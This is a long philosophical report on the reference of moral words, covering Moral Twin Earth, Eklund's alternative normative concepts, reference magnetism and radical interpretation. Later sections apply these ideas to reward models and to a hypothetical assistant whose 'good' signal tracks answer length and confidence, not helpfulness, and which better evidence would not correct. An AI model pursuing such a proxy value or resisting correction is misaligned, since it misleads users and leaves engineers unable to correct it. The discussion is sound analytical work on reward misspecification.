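Jackson's theory therefore faces the objection too, and Horgan and Timmons made the theory their main target in 2009. The case seems to favour the claim that any two concepts with the same practical role must refer to the same property, which *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* calls referential stability. One thought experiment cannot establish a necessary connection between role and reference, and Matti Eklund has asked in general terms whether there is one.

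### Does Boyd's theory really make this prediction?

Väyrynen thinks that step 3 misreads the theory. According to Boyd, the causal links that matter are those that help people find out about a property, so we have to ask what would happen if both communities kept reasoning. Their views might converge. In that case the same property has very probably regulated both words all along, and the causal theorist can agree that the two communities merely had competing theories of it.

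The two communities might also never converge, even without bias and accident. A moral realist will say that at most one of them is approaching the truth about moral goodness, and that the other must differ in some important respect. Its "good" may have a different role, its early beliefs may have been too far from the truth, or its methods may be unreliable for this subject. Väyrynen argues that in each case it is no longer intuitively clear that the two communities are talking about the same thing, so the causal theory has no clear intuition to contradict.

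The argument is convincing where the failure lies in the role, but less so where the role stays the same. Suppose the twins are careful and unbiased, get steadily better at recognising which acts pass Kant's test, and feel guilty when they fail it. Väyrynen allows that they may be inquiring reliably into some other property, for which he borrows the name "quoodness". Many people would say instead that the twins have a different morality from ours, and would want to argue with them.

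### Disagreement without a shared meaning

A popular response is to accept that the words differ in reference but reject step 4. Geirsson distinguishes what a phrase refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to. At a party, someone says that the man drinking a martini is over six feet tall. She means Phil, but his martini glass contains water, and a man behind him has the party's only martini. Her listener can still disagree with her about Phil's height. Two people can even disagree when their word refers to nothing, as chemists once did about phlogiston.

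These examples refute the general principle that disagreement requires words with a common reference, but they help less with the Moral Twin Earth case. The people at the party both have Phil in mind, but we still need to explain what the Earthling and the twin have in common, if not a property.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain the disagreement between Earthlings and Twin Earthlings as one about how to use words. They trace the inference from real disagreement to shared meaning back to R. M. Hare, who argued that a missionary and a cannibal mean the same by "good". In their view, the two sides may be disagreeing about which concept the word should express. Two officials who agree on every fact about a houseboat may still dispute whether it counts as a "house", and the dispute is serious if a tax depends on it. Much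 more depends on "good", since people use it to decide what to do and whom to blame. Plunkett and Sundell can therefore say that the choice of concept matters to the Earthling because it will influence who gets killed, which would answer the objection that she cares about killing and not about vocabulary.

Merli, in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), argues that the Earthling and the twin disagree about what to do, even if their moral judgements are about different properties. Each must reach a final "ought" before acting, and that "ought" expresses an attitude instead of describing anything. This explains the disagreement well, but only by giving up the causal theory for the "ought" that settles what to do.

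Elliott and Isserow defend Jackson's kind of theory, which they call analytic naturalism, and they want the two sides to have conflicting beliefs. They distinguish disagreement, a relation between people's beliefs, from dispute, the attempt to put a disagreement into words. Suppose Kano has told Sonya that a match will begin when it next rains. He sees storm clouds in the east and says the match will begin soon, and she answers that the wind is blowing from the west. Both statements could be true, but she has still expressed a disagreement, because he can work out what her remark implies about the match.

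Suppose Sonya comes from Earth and Kano from the other community. She says giving to charity is obligatory, he says it isn't, and each is right by the standards of their own morality. But both think such judgments have implications outside morality. Sonya believes that people usually have weighty reasons to give that have nothing to do with self-interest, and that all things considered they ought to give unless the sacrifice would be too great. Kano believes neither. So they still disagree, and the similarity of their moralities makes this likely, because both connect "obligatory" with weighty reasons in the same way.

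This seems right, but it moves the problem to "reason" and "ought". *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* notes that philosophers can easily restate the objection for those words. If Kano's "ought, all things considered" also referred to a different property from Sonya's, those beliefs could both be true. Elliott and Isserow anticipate this objection and reply that folk morality has many other connections, for example with how virtuous people can be expected to behave. Those predictions do use ordinary descriptive words, but it would be odd if a disagreement about whether to help the poor rested on a prediction about behaviour.

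### How good is the evidence?

Step 5 relies on an intuition that Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk in 2013. Horgan and Timmons, who invented the objection, replied to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Janice Dowell's more general criticism, as Sinhababu reports it in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (2018), contrasts their thought experiment with Putnam's. Putnam asks English speakers to use their own word, by judging whether some liquid is water. Horgan and Timmons ask them whether their word means the same as a word in an imaginary language, or whether speakers of the two languages could disagree. Being competent with "good" doesn't make anyone an expert on those questions.

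Sinhababu grants the point and constructs a case that avoids it. An astronaut wakes up in an alien hospital with a head injury. The nurse asks whether it is right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others, and he judges that it is wrong. The nurse explains that there are two nearly identical planets. On one, overall happiness regulates moral concepts and everyone approves of pushing. On the other, respect for persons regulates them and everyone objects. She then learns that the astronaut comes from the first planet, so the injury must have scrambled his moral judgement. The question is whether he should now conclude that pushing is right.

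Sinhababu expects most readers to answer no. If the question had been whether water is H2O or XYZ, and XYZ turned out to regulate "water" at home, the astronaut would accept that water is XYZ. The case has only one speaker, so the judgement cannot be about the meaning of a foreign word, and it is hard to see whom the astronaut could be negotiating with about concepts. The case is therefore a problem for Dowell as well as for Plunkett and Sundell.

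A defender of Boyd might explain the difference by saying that people defer to experts about chemistry but not about right and wrong. This is plausible, but it weakens Boyd's analogy between morals and science, because he thinks deference to experts is one of the mechanisms by which a property regulates a word.

In a second case from Sinhababu, equality proves to be a brief exception, and over the whole of history "right" was mostly regulated by the dominance of certain classes, races and one sex. The causal theory then seems to imply that sexism and racism are right. Boyd could answer, as he did about kings, that such uses are distortions. But his definition of regulation allows whatever maintains the hierarchy to regulate "right", provided that a society's statements about what is "right" become steadily truer of it. The theory avoids the implication only if history has gone, and continues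 to go, roughly as Boyd hopes.

*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* also uses a single thinker. It starts from Paul Boghossian's story of Peter, who moves from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth without noticing. After some time he has two "water" concepts and cannot tell them apart. He thinks that there is water in this lake, remembers that there was water in a lake back home, and concludes that both lakes contain water. On an externalist view such as the causal theory, he has committed a fallacy that he could not discover by reflection. In the paper's own case, a man called Simon moves between planets where different properties regulate "ought". If he compared an old duty with a new one, his reasoning would contain the same hidden flaw. Many philosophers already tolerate this result for water. Whether it is worse for "ought" depends on how far one thinks a person must be able to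 know the content of his own deliberations.

According to Rubin's *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), several critics advise realists to accept that the two communities do not disagree. That advice is harder to follow if non-philosophers share the intuition that the communities do disagree. In the blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2018), John Park tested whether they share it by presenting a simplified version of the story and asking whether the Earthling and the twin use their moral terms to talk about the same thing or different things.

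| Group | People | Same thing | Different things | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, United States | 116 | 28% | 70% | 2% |
| Lay people, Singapore | 102 | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Philosophers with doctorates | 53 | 40% | 41% | 19% |

Both lay groups favoured the causal theory's answer, and the philosophers split almost evenly. These figures are preliminary because Park was still running replications when he published them. A commenter on the post objected that Park asked what the words are about, while the argument depends on whether people judge that the two speakers disagree. People might say both that the speakers mean different things and that they disagree.

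Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer, in *It's common sense*, give some reason to expect this. In their two preregistered studies, ordinary English speakers said that people disagreed when their intentions clashed but their beliefs did not. If people use "disagreement" this broadly, step 5 may be true and step 4 false. Other findings make step 5 less secure. Park cites Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), among others, as evidence that most people think both sides of a moral dispute between cultures can be correct. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) report a survey in which most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues.

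Even the comparison with water is less straightforward than textbooks suggest. *A dose of reality for moral twin earth* (Wisdom, 2021) found that competent English speakers do not all use natural-kind words as Putnam's account requires. These results don't show that the causal theory is true of "good", but they do suggest that philosophers should not reject it by appealing to what everyone supposedly finds obvious.

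### Regulation and the rated answers

The Moral Twin Earth objection has little force against a causal theory of the score, because reward models with different raters hardly seem to disagree. The difficulty lies in Boyd's own conditions for reference.

In the thousand rated pairs, helpfulness affects the score only through the rater's judgement. If an answer becomes more helpful but the rater doesn't notice, her mark stays the same and so does the training. Helpfulness could still be the property the score tracks, because human goods also affect the word "good" only through people's judgements, and H2O affects "water" through sight and taste. For Boyd, reference depends on whether something corrects the judgements when they depart from the property.

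Nothing in training keeps the network's scores tied to helpfulness when the rater's marks go against it. At some stage, a network might give the more helpful answer the higher score in all 1,000 pairs, and so agree with 970 of the marks. In the other 30 pairs the marks favour the less helpful answer, so the loss is high and further updates push the network towards that answer. If it learns all 30, its accuracy about helpfulness falls from 100 to 97 per cent. The scores match the rater's judgement more and more closely throughout training, but after a certain point they match helpfulness less closely. A network that measured length and confidence would agree with 960 marks, and training would push it away from that property too.

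By Boyd's test, then, the rater's judgement is the best of the three candidates. The same reasoning does not make a child's word "dog" refer to whatever her father calls a dog. Unlike the reward model, which has only the marks to learn from, she will hear other people use the word, see pictures of coyotes and perhaps ask a vet, all of which can correct what she learned from her father.

Several of Boyd's conditions fail if the property is supposed to be helpfulness:

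- Exclusiveness fails, since 930 of the pairs provide as much access to length and confidence as to helpfulness.
- Nobody passes on to the network any roughly true beliefs about helpfulness, beyond what the marks reveal.
- The only expert it can defer to is the rater, whose mistakes are the problem.
- The tendency to improve ends when the engineers stop training and freeze the network.

A procedure that recognises clear cases may well exist, because a network that matches most marks will usually score the more helpful answer higher. But it will usually also score the longer and more confident answer higher.

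Freezing the network also affects whether the rater's judgement could be what the score tracks, because the same answer will get the same score next year, however much the rater has learned in the meantime. The score can still be about something, since words in dead languages still refer although nobody corrects their use any more. A causal theorist can say that the training history settled what the score is about. On this view, the score is about the judgements this rater made during training, and it is mistaken about a new answer if it differs from what she would have said then.

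Boyd's theory, however, is about words used by a community, and the closest counterpart may be the company's whole practice of scoring answers. Suppose that auditors check the facts in every answer and reverse the 30 mistaken marks. The new marks match helpfulness in 1,000 pairs, the rater's original judgement in 970, and length and confidence in 930. If the company retrains on corrected marks year after year, and keeps finding errors that earlier auditors missed, its scores will tend to become more accurate about helpfulness. The rater's preference for fluent answers would then resemble the divine right of kings, a distortion that other parts of the practice can correct. A company that asks a language model to grade answers as "helpful" adds another kind of causal link, through a word borrowed from human speakers.

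## Whether one normative role can go with two properties

Horgan and Timmons objected that, on the causal theory, "good" could guide action in the same way on two planets and still refer to different properties. In *Alternative Normative Concepts*, Matti Eklund (2012) asks what would follow if this could happen, and imagines a community whose language is much like English. Its words "good", "right" and "ought" have the same normative role as ours, so people there rely on them to decide what to do just as we do, but the words apply to different acts. Members of this community could be right about everything they "ought" to do, in their sense of the word, and always do it, without doing what they ought to do in our sense.

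The scenario concerns the "ought" that settles a decision. Someone may believe that a plan is prudent but immoral, and then wonder what she should do. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Metaethics and the conceptual ethics of normativity*, use "authoritative" for the kind of normativity that settles her question. Eklund has words for this kind of normativity in mind, and he marks the other community's versions with an asterisk, as in "what they ought* to do".

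### A dilemma for theories of reference

Eklund's argument applies to any theory on which something besides normative role helps to fix what "ought" refers to.

1. Either such a community is possible or it is not.
2. If it is impossible, every theory that implies its possibility is false, including Boyd's and Jackson's.
3. If it is possible, suppose that people know everything about what they ought to do and what they ought* to do. Either a further question remains about which of the two to follow, or no question remains.
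4. If a further question remains, neither community can state it.
5. If no question remains, normative questions matter less than they seemed to.
6. So a defender of such a theory must accept that the theory is false, that there is a question nobody can ask, or that normative questions matter less than they seemed to.

Boyd's theory implies that the community is possible, because causal links help to fix reference. Jackson's theory implies the same, because debate could end in different moralities for different communities, as he accepts. Jackson could avoid this result by defining mature folk morality as whichever morality is correct, but that would make his theory trivial.

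David Copp's hybrid theory is a less obvious case. According to Copp, someone who calls lying wrong says that a justified standard prohibits it, and also conveys her support for that standard. The first part is supposed to explain the second, since people naturally support standards that they call justified. But "justified" is also a normative word, so Copp's account should apply to it too. The speaker then literally says only that a standard with some property F prohibits lying, and a person could say that without supporting the standard. If the content doesn't explain the attitude, two communities could convey the same attitude with words for different properties.

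The dilemma has an advantage over the Moral Twin Earth argument because it doesn't depend on any intuition about whether the two communities mean the same thing. It also affects non-naturalist theories, because two communities could use "ought" for different non-natural properties. Wedgwood's theory avoids the dilemma because he holds that the role alone determines the reference.

### The child and the two "oughts"

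Eklund asks us to suppose that a deontological theory is true of what people ought to do and a consequentialist theory is true of what they ought* to do. Members of the community that uses "ought*" are about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. We object, and they reply.

| What we can truly say | What they can truly say |
|---|---|
| They ought not to sacrifice the child. | They ought* to sacrifice the child. |
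| What they ought* to do is not what they really ought to do. | What they ought to do is not what they really ought* to do. |
| People ought to do what they ought to do. | People ought* to do what they ought* to do. |

Both sides know all of these facts. The others agree that they ought not to kill the child, and we agree that they ought* to. We may still feel, as the child dies, that they have made a terrible mistake. They may feel the same about us when we pass up a chance to increase happiness.

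It is hard to say what the mistake would be. If we ask which acts are *really* right, the answer favours us, because the right acts are the ones our word "right" applies to. The other community gets the same result when it asks which acts are really right*. Asking which word people *should* use, or have most *reason* to use, raises the same problem again, because the other community has its own counterparts of "should" and "reason".

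We might try to put the question neutrally, in non-normative vocabulary, by asking whether "ought" or "ought*" stands for the more fundamental property. The philosopher Ted Sider has similarly suggested that a dispute about whether beauty is objective could be a dispute about whether some aesthetic words mark more fundamental divisions in the world than others. Eklund answers with an example in which one community calls food "tasty" when it contains enough of a particular chemical, while another community's use of the word follows no such simple pattern. The first community's "tasty" stands for a more natural property, but nobody would conclude that its members have better taste. Likewise, discovering that happiness was a more fundamental property than respect for persons would seem irrelevant to whether to kill the child.

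Someone could insist that a further question exists even though no language can express it. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, calls this rather desperate, since presumably nobody can think about a question that nobody can state.

### If there is no further question

The alternative is to say that some acts are right, others are right*, and there is nothing more to add. A person who accepts this could still care as much as before about what she ought to do. Eklund calls this attitude complacent and thinks it more reasonable to conclude that normative questions are less important than they seemed. Whatever the first person says in support of following "ought", a member of the other community can say just as truly in support of following "ought*".

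This is convincing if the importance is objective, but it gives us less reason to change what we care about. "Reasonable" is also a normative word, and someone who learns about "ought*" learns nothing about the child that would make her death less bad.

In his later work, including *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Eklund raises the problem for one kind of realist. He calls two concepts conflicting alternatives if they have the same normative role but ascribe different properties. A "mere realist" holds that some normative claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. She can accept conflicting alternatives, because there may be equally objective facts about what we ought to do and what we ought* to do. An "ardent realist" believes in addition that reality itself favours some ways of acting, so she has to explain what gives one concept a special status. Eklund thinks this belief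 often lies behind what realists say, though he may himself hold that there is no further question.

Explaining the special status raises the same difficulty as before. If "privileged" is normative, the other community's concepts will be privileged*. If it is descriptive, it doesn't seem to address what a person wonders when deciding which concept to follow, and someone could always propose a different descriptive property as the one that matters.

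Justin Clarke-Doane and Olle Risberg favour the view that the remaining question is practical. Once I know what I ought to do and what I ought* to do, I still have to decide what to do, and no further fact can settle that decision. This explains why something seems to remain open without positing a question we cannot express. It does not help the ardent realist, however, because our disagreement with the people who sacrifice the child would be a conflict between decisions, and they would not have overlooked anything.

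The problem might also be small if the two concepts almost always agreed. A theorist could then say that what matters is whether an act counts as right by every concept with that role, and treat the few cases where they disagree as unsettled. Eklund replies that this theorist would effectively have given up her original theory, because she would now care most about what the normative role guarantees and less about what her own word "right" refers to.

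### What would rule the scenario out

Ardent realists could avoid the problem if conflicting alternatives were impossible. For this they need Referential Normativity, the thesis that if two words or concepts conventionally have the same normative role, that role guarantees that they have the same reference. Eklund named the thesis in his 2017 book but did not commit himself to it. In *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2021) argue that it is false.

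They think a defender has to show that the role guarantees that the word attributes a property, and the same property whoever uses the word. The defender also has to show that the role determines which property this is, precisely enough to settle which possible acts have it. Both results must follow from principles of interpretation that work for ordinary words too. Under such principles, saying what a word refers to should help explain how people reason and act, and should set a standard of truth that is not arbitrary given how they use the word.

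The fact that a word guides action is not enough to determine what it refers to. The Schroeters describe a glutton who thinks only about pizza. The word "pizza" guides his choices and feelings much as "good" guides other people's, yet it refers to flat bread with tomato sauce and cheese. He would still call the same food "pizza" if his appetite changed, which helps to explain why the word refers to the food. Someone whose priorities changed, by contrast, might stop calling the same acts "right".

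To give the thesis its best chance, the Schroeters consider an invented word, "N", whose only rule is that anyone who calls an act N must choose, deliberate and feel about it in certain ways. Such a word might merely express an attitude, as "yuck" does, so they add two more rules. Speakers must use "N" in logical arguments like any other predicate. They must also use it to build and correct a stable classification of acts, learning from one another and removing inconsistencies. The Schroeters accept that "N" then behaves like a word for a property.

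The rules still don't determine which property "N" refers to. Anne applies "N" only to acts of selfless charity, Beth to wanton cruelty, Chris to whatever satisfies a current whim, and Doug to eating pizza. Each belongs to an isolated community that roughly agrees with them, and all four follow the rules perfectly. Suppose an interpreter says that all four use "N" to refer to maximizing happiness. This may help explain what Anne does, but it is useless for understanding Beth, Chris or Doug. It also makes most of Doug's judgements false by a standard that has no basis in how he or his neighbours use the word.

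Wedgwood could answer that the standard is not arbitrary if there are facts about which preferences are correct. But he would then face the Schroeters' earlier objection that following a rule about action gives no reason to think a person's word refers to a normative property at all. Robbie Williams has tried to give such a reason by treating normatively important properties as reference magnets.

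Even a successful defence of Referential Normativity might not be enough. Another community could have concepts that guide action in a slightly different way from ours and apply to different acts. Referential Normativity would not cover this case, because the roles differ, yet we could still wonder which set of concepts to live by. Eklund calls this the embarrassment of riches. A precise account of the role is therefore risky for the defender, because the more exactly she describes the role, the easier it is to imagine a slightly different one.

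### Treating reference as an ethical question

Golub's *Normative reference as a normative question* defends sameness of reference in another way. He considers a community whose moral code centres on preserving personal honour and eliminating impurity. Its members use "wrong" to guide choices and criticise one another, but many of their verdicts are the opposite of ours. Golub thinks we disagree with them about what is wrong, and that no causal theory can explain this disagreement. So few of their moral beliefs are true that wrongness can hardly regulate their use of the word.

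Golub's solution is a form of expressivism. "Genocide is wrong" expresses disapproval of acts with a certain property, together with the belief that genocide has that property. For a utilitarian, the property may be failing to maximize happiness, and for an egoist, it may be harming the speaker's interests. They have the same concept because they both combine disapproval and belief in this way. To find out what "wrong" refers to in the honour community, one then has to work out by moral argument which acts are wrong there. If the best argument shows that the same natural features make acts wrong everywhere, the word has the same reference everywhere. Golub accepts that people can therefore be almost entirely ignorant of what their own moral words refer to.

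This explains how people can disagree about morality even when their verdicts have little in common, but it doesn't remove the symmetry between "ought" and "ought*". A philosopher from the honour community could follow the same procedure and conclude that "wrong" refers to dishonour everywhere, including in our language. Golub would answer that this philosopher is mistaken about ethics. Golub may be right, but he would be using "wrong" in our sense to say so.

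In 2022, Golub argued more directly that expressivism can meet Eklund's challenge. On Golub's view, we can ignore alternative concepts that don't compete with ours, and where they do compete, moral argument can show that our claims are true and the rival claims are false. Eklund asks what would make our claims true and the others false. If the world does, any realist could say the same, and if the normative role does, the embarrassment of riches returns. A deflationary account of truth like Sinclair's doesn't help either, since it only reflects that speakers express approval whenever they use "ought" and doesn't show that anything in reality supports their claims.

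### A trained system with its own "good"

Eklund writes about communities of speakers, and he does not extrapolate his scenario to trained systems as this report does. Suppose an assistant has an internal value signal with the same normative role as our "good". It ranks possible answers by this signal, gives the one that ranks highest, and treats the result as settling what to do. Suppose also that the good answer to a question is always the more helpful one, while the assistant's signal is about length and confidence.

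In the thousand rated pairs, this assistant always chooses the longer and more confident answer, which is the less helpful one in 70 pairs. Yet all its judgements about what is "good", in its own sense, are true, and it never acts against them. A system could therefore succeed at what it calls "good" without succeeding at what is good. A more capable assistant of this kind would only be better at finding long and confident answers. The scenario doesn't show that any actual system is like this, or how often training would produce one.

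If Referential Normativity is true, the example is impossible as described. A signal with exactly our normative role would be about goodness, and the 70 choices would rest on false judgements. The assistant would behave the same way in either case, so we could not tell from its choices alone whether it was wrong about goodness or right about something else. The difference could matter when engineers try to correct the assistant. Better evidence about which answers are good might correct false beliefs about goodness, but it would give an assistant whose signal is about another property no reason to change its judgements.

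If a system's signal guides choice but has no connection with guilt, blame or advice, its role differs from that of our "good". Referential Normativity would then also not guarantee that the two have the same reference.

Engineers don't have to answer Eklund's further question before correcting such a system. They can truly say that it ought to give the more helpful answer, and retrain it for that reason. It might be equally true that the system "ought*" to give the longer answer, but that would trouble only engineers who also wanted to claim that their concept is objectively privileged over the system's.

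## Proposals for what breaks the tie between candidate properties

When the use of a word fits several properties equally well, either some further principle determines which one the word refers to, or it refers to none of them in particular. Philosophers have proposed two such principles. One is that some properties are easier to refer to than others, and the other is that a word refers to whatever makes its users most reasonable.

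### Green, grue and elite properties

A jeweller examines 500 emeralds, finds that they are all green, and concludes that all emeralds are green. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that such evidence fits a rival conclusion just as well. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before some future date T, or blue and first observed after T. Every emerald the jeweller has seen is grue as well as green. Her past statements would all be true if her word "green" meant grue, but she would then be predicting that emeralds first observed after T will be blue.

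Nobody thinks she means grue, and David Lewis suggested a reason. Some properties are more natural than others. The most natural might be those of fundamental physics, such as charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms would be. Green does better than grue on this measure. The correct interpretation of a language must then do well in two respects, which can be written as a sum:

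total = fit + w × naturalness

Fit is the number of firmly held beliefs that come out true, naturalness is a score for the properties assigned to the words, and the weight w sets how much naturalness counts. Green and grue fit equally well, so naturalness decides between them. Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, calls this the folklore version of Lewis's view because he thinks Lewis's own account of thought was different.

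Dunaway and McPherson (2016), in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem*, apply reference magnetism to moral words. They argue that a moral realist needs a single theory of reference that explains both why "water" changes its reference on Twin Earth and why moral words seem to keep theirs on Moral Twin Earth.

Some philosophers use naturalness to break the tie, but Lewis's measure of it gives them little help, since definitions of "maximizes happiness" and "passes Kant's test" in terms of particles would both be unimaginably long. As Williams explains, these philosophers therefore count the basic properties of any serious science, not just physics, as fully natural, or elite. They hold that moral theory is such a science and that permissibility is one of its basic properties.

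Suppose that Kant was right about which acts are permissible, and that people on Earth have 100 firm beliefs about permissibility. Suppose also that 90 of these beliefs are true if "permissible" refers to maximizing happiness, and 70 are true if it refers to passing Kant's test. If the greater naturalness of passing Kant's test outweighs the 20 extra true beliefs, "permissible" refers to passing Kant's test on both Earth and Moral Twin Earth, and 30 of the Earthlings' beliefs are false. With "water", naturalness favours neither H2O nor XYZ, because both are perfectly good chemical kinds, so the word's reference depends on how local speakers use it.

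Someone who doubts that morality has elite properties can still use part of this account. Dunaway and McPherson offer a debunking version, which explains why moral words *appear* to have stable reference without granting that they do. The explanation might be that people hear the two communities as talking about one thing because they take moral properties to stand out from all others, whether or not any property does.

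One difficulty for the main account is that there may be too many elite properties. Schroeter and Schroeter point out that magnetism cannot determine whether moral words refer to maximizing preferences, human flourishing or conforming to Kant's test if all three mark real divisions in nature. Williams develops this into a counterexample about a community of egoists, who believe that the right act is always the one that best serves the agent's own interests. Self-interest could well be a basic property in economics or psychology, which would make it as elite as permissibility, and it fits the egoists' beliefs better. On the main account, their moral words would therefore refer to self-interest, even though they use those words to guide choice and blame just as we do, so reference would not be stable. Redefining "elite" does not help as long as some elite property of actions differs from the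 moral one, because a community could always mistake that property for rightness.

Mark van Roojen's version makes naturalness relative to a discipline, so self-interest might be elite for economics but not for ethics. The Schroeters object that someone presumably counts as doing ethics because of what she is thinking about, which is what a theory of reference was supposed to explain. One could instead identify the discipline by the role its concepts play in people's lives, which is close to what Williams does.

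### Radical interpretation and the bubble

Williams starts from whole minds instead of single words. An interpretation, for him, assigns beliefs and desires to a person at each moment. Every person has countless possible interpretations, including some that assign her bizarre beliefs, such as that lizard people run the Earth. Radical interpretation is the view that the correct interpretation is the one that best accounts for how a person is disposed to act, given what she has experienced.

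Lewis showed that an interpretation can make a person coherent without accounting for her well. Coherence requires that her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and change with the evidence, and that she choose whatever has the highest expected value given her own beliefs and desires. For any sensible interpretation, there is a deviant one that agrees with it about everything in a bubble of space and time around her but gives her no opinions or wishes about anything outside.

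Suppose that Mara sends money to a family abroad after a flood. On the sensible interpretation, she thinks the money has an 80 per cent chance of reaching them, gives that outcome a value of 10 and gives failure a value of 0, so sending it is worth 8 to her. On the deviant interpretation, she has no view about whether the family exists, and what she values at 8 is pressing the button and seeing the confirmation. One can construct such a rival for anyone. Let b be a complete course of events inside the bubble, including the person's own action, and let w be a complete possible world. The sensible interpretation gives b the expected value

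V(b) = Σ P(w | b) × U(w), summed over all worlds w,

where P is her degree of belief and U the value she gives to a world. The deviant interpretation treats V(b) as the value she gives to b for its own sake. Since everything she experiences and does is inside the bubble, the two interpretations recommend the same action in every situation. No test of her behaviour could distinguish them.

The problem with the deviant Mara seems to be that she cares about a confirmation screen for no reason. Lewis thought that interpretations should also make people reasonable in *what* they believe and want. An interpretation that gives someone a basic desire for a saucer of mud is bad, even if all her choices serve that desire. Williams proposes, more precisely, that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person responds best to the reasons she has.

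This also deals with "grue" without appealing to elite properties. If 500 green emeralds give the jeweller reason to believe that all emeralds are green, and no reason to believe that all are grue, then she is more reasonable if she means green. The result depends on this claim about evidence, which some philosophers reject because they hold that all coherent starting beliefs are equally good. It also applies only to concepts that people use to generalize from samples. Wrongness, failing to maximize happiness and failing to serve one's own interests all support generalizations, so it cannot decide between them. Williams needs a different kind of reason for moral concepts, and he takes it from blame.

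### From blame to wrongness

Sally learns that Harry cheated in an exam and judges that his cheating was W, where W is one of her concepts and we don't yet know what it refers to. Williams's derivation can be set out in five steps.

1. The correct interpretation of Sally is the one that makes her most responsive to reasons.
2. When Sally judges that an act is W, this makes her blame the person who did it, unless she thinks there was an excuse. When she judges that an act is not W, this stops her from blaming anyone for it.
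3. The interpretation that makes Sally most responsive to reasons overall is also one that makes the most sense of this link with blame.
4. People who respond to reasons blame someone directly for an act they judge to be wrong and unexcused, and do not blame anyone for an act they judge not to be wrong. Only wrongness makes sense of both reactions.
5. So W denotes wrongness.

Step 4 rules out rival properties that are too broad or too narrow. If W stood for a property that some innocent acts have, Sally would sometimes blame people without good reason, so every act with the property must be wrong. If W stood for something narrower than wrongness, such as deceiving people out of self-interest, then judging that an act was not W would be a poor reason to withhold blame, since the act might be wrong in another way. So every wrong act must have the property too. On Lewis's criterion, properties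 are identical if the same things have them in every possible case, so W stands for wrongness.

The fourth step is a first-order moral premise, a claim about what people should be blamed for and not about language. Williams accepts that it is disputable. It includes no view about *which* acts are wrong. Sally may be a utilitarian in a world where Kant was right, and her concept still denotes wrongness, because she reached utilitarianism by thinking about cases and arguing with friends. Her mistake is reasonable, so it is also reasonable for her to blame people who fail to maximize happiness.

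The third step can fail. Suzy, another of Williams's characters, also blames people for acts that are W, but she has a basic disposition, which no argument could change, to judge an act W whenever it fails to maximize happiness. The way she forms these judgements is unreasonable if W denotes wrongness, and the way she blames people is unreasonable if W denotes failing to maximize happiness. Williams concludes that her concept does not determinately denote wrongness, and he restricts his claim about stable reference accordingly. He thinks this is the right result for such a strange thinker.

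Williams can use the distinction between Sally and Suzy to answer the Schroeters' objection to Wedgwood. Theo calls whichever option wins a coin toss "better". On Williams's view, he is like Suzy, because his basic way of applying the word makes no sense if it refers to what is really better. But this answer depends heavily on which of a person's dispositions are basic, and communities on Moral Twin Earth are rarely described in enough detail to tell.

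Williams also discusses Sarpek, who belongs to a culture that prizes honour and who blames Theresa for being kind. If Sarpek's upbringing justifies both his belief that kindness is wrong and his blame, he is like Sally. If it justifies neither, he may be like Suzy. The case is harder if his belief is justified but his blame isn't, because Theresa has done nothing blameworthy. Williams replies that no interpretation could then make Sarpek fully reasonable, but that one on which he has false beliefs about wrongness still comes closest.

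The derivation takes for granted what people experience and what they are doing. Sally hears *that Harry cheated*, and she *blames Harry*. These descriptions already specify what her states are about, and radical interpretation only extends this content to her other beliefs and desires. Williams acknowledges that a complete theory would have to explain the content of experience and action separately.

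### Simple functions and natural abstractions

Machine learning seems to have a counterpart of magnetism. Engineers can train a network to minimize

loss + λ × complexity,

where the loss measures how badly the network fits the data and λ sets how much complexity counts against it. With the signs reversed, this looks much like Lewis's sum. Networks tend to favour simple functions even without an explicit penalty. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found that random settings of a small network's parameters produced simple functions far more often than complex ones. A reward model is therefore unlikely to learn a grue-like rule such as "more helpful for questions of up to 50 words, longer for all others", unless the data call for it.

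But a bias towards simple functions affects which function a network learns, while magnetism concerns what the finished network's score is about. Engineers who agree about every number in the network could still disagree about magnetism. If simplicity leads a network to measure length, someone who accepts magnetism can still say that its score is about helpfulness and is often wrong.

Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe a property. Goodman defined "bleen" by exchanging green and blue in the definition of "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green": grue if first observed before T and bleen if first observed after it. Similarly, which properties are simple for a network depends on its architecture and input format. Length is easy to compute from a text, whereas helpfulness depends on what the reader is trying to do, so a network's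 bias may well favour length even though helpfulness matters more.

The same problem arises if one applies Lewis's sum to the thousand rated pairs. Helpfulness fits the marks on 30 fewer pairs than the rater's judgement does, so it scores higher if its greater naturalness is worth more than 30 pairs. The network's reproduction of the rater's mistakes would then not count decisively against helpfulness. But length and confidence fit only 10 fewer pairs than helpfulness, and would score higher still if they were more natural by an amount worth more than 10 pairs. They probably would be more natural on Lewis's original measure, since counting words is easy to define. Several candidates might be elite under the more generous measure, since psychologists study judgement and linguists study the length of texts.

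AI researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a more ambitious candidate. It holds that very different learners will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts, because those concepts summarize the information about a thing that is relevant to distant events. The movements of individual gas molecules make almost no difference to distant events, but the gas's temperature and pressure do, so any good learner will have a use for those two concepts. If helpfulness were such a concept, a network would probably learn it, and a value signal could come to depend on it.

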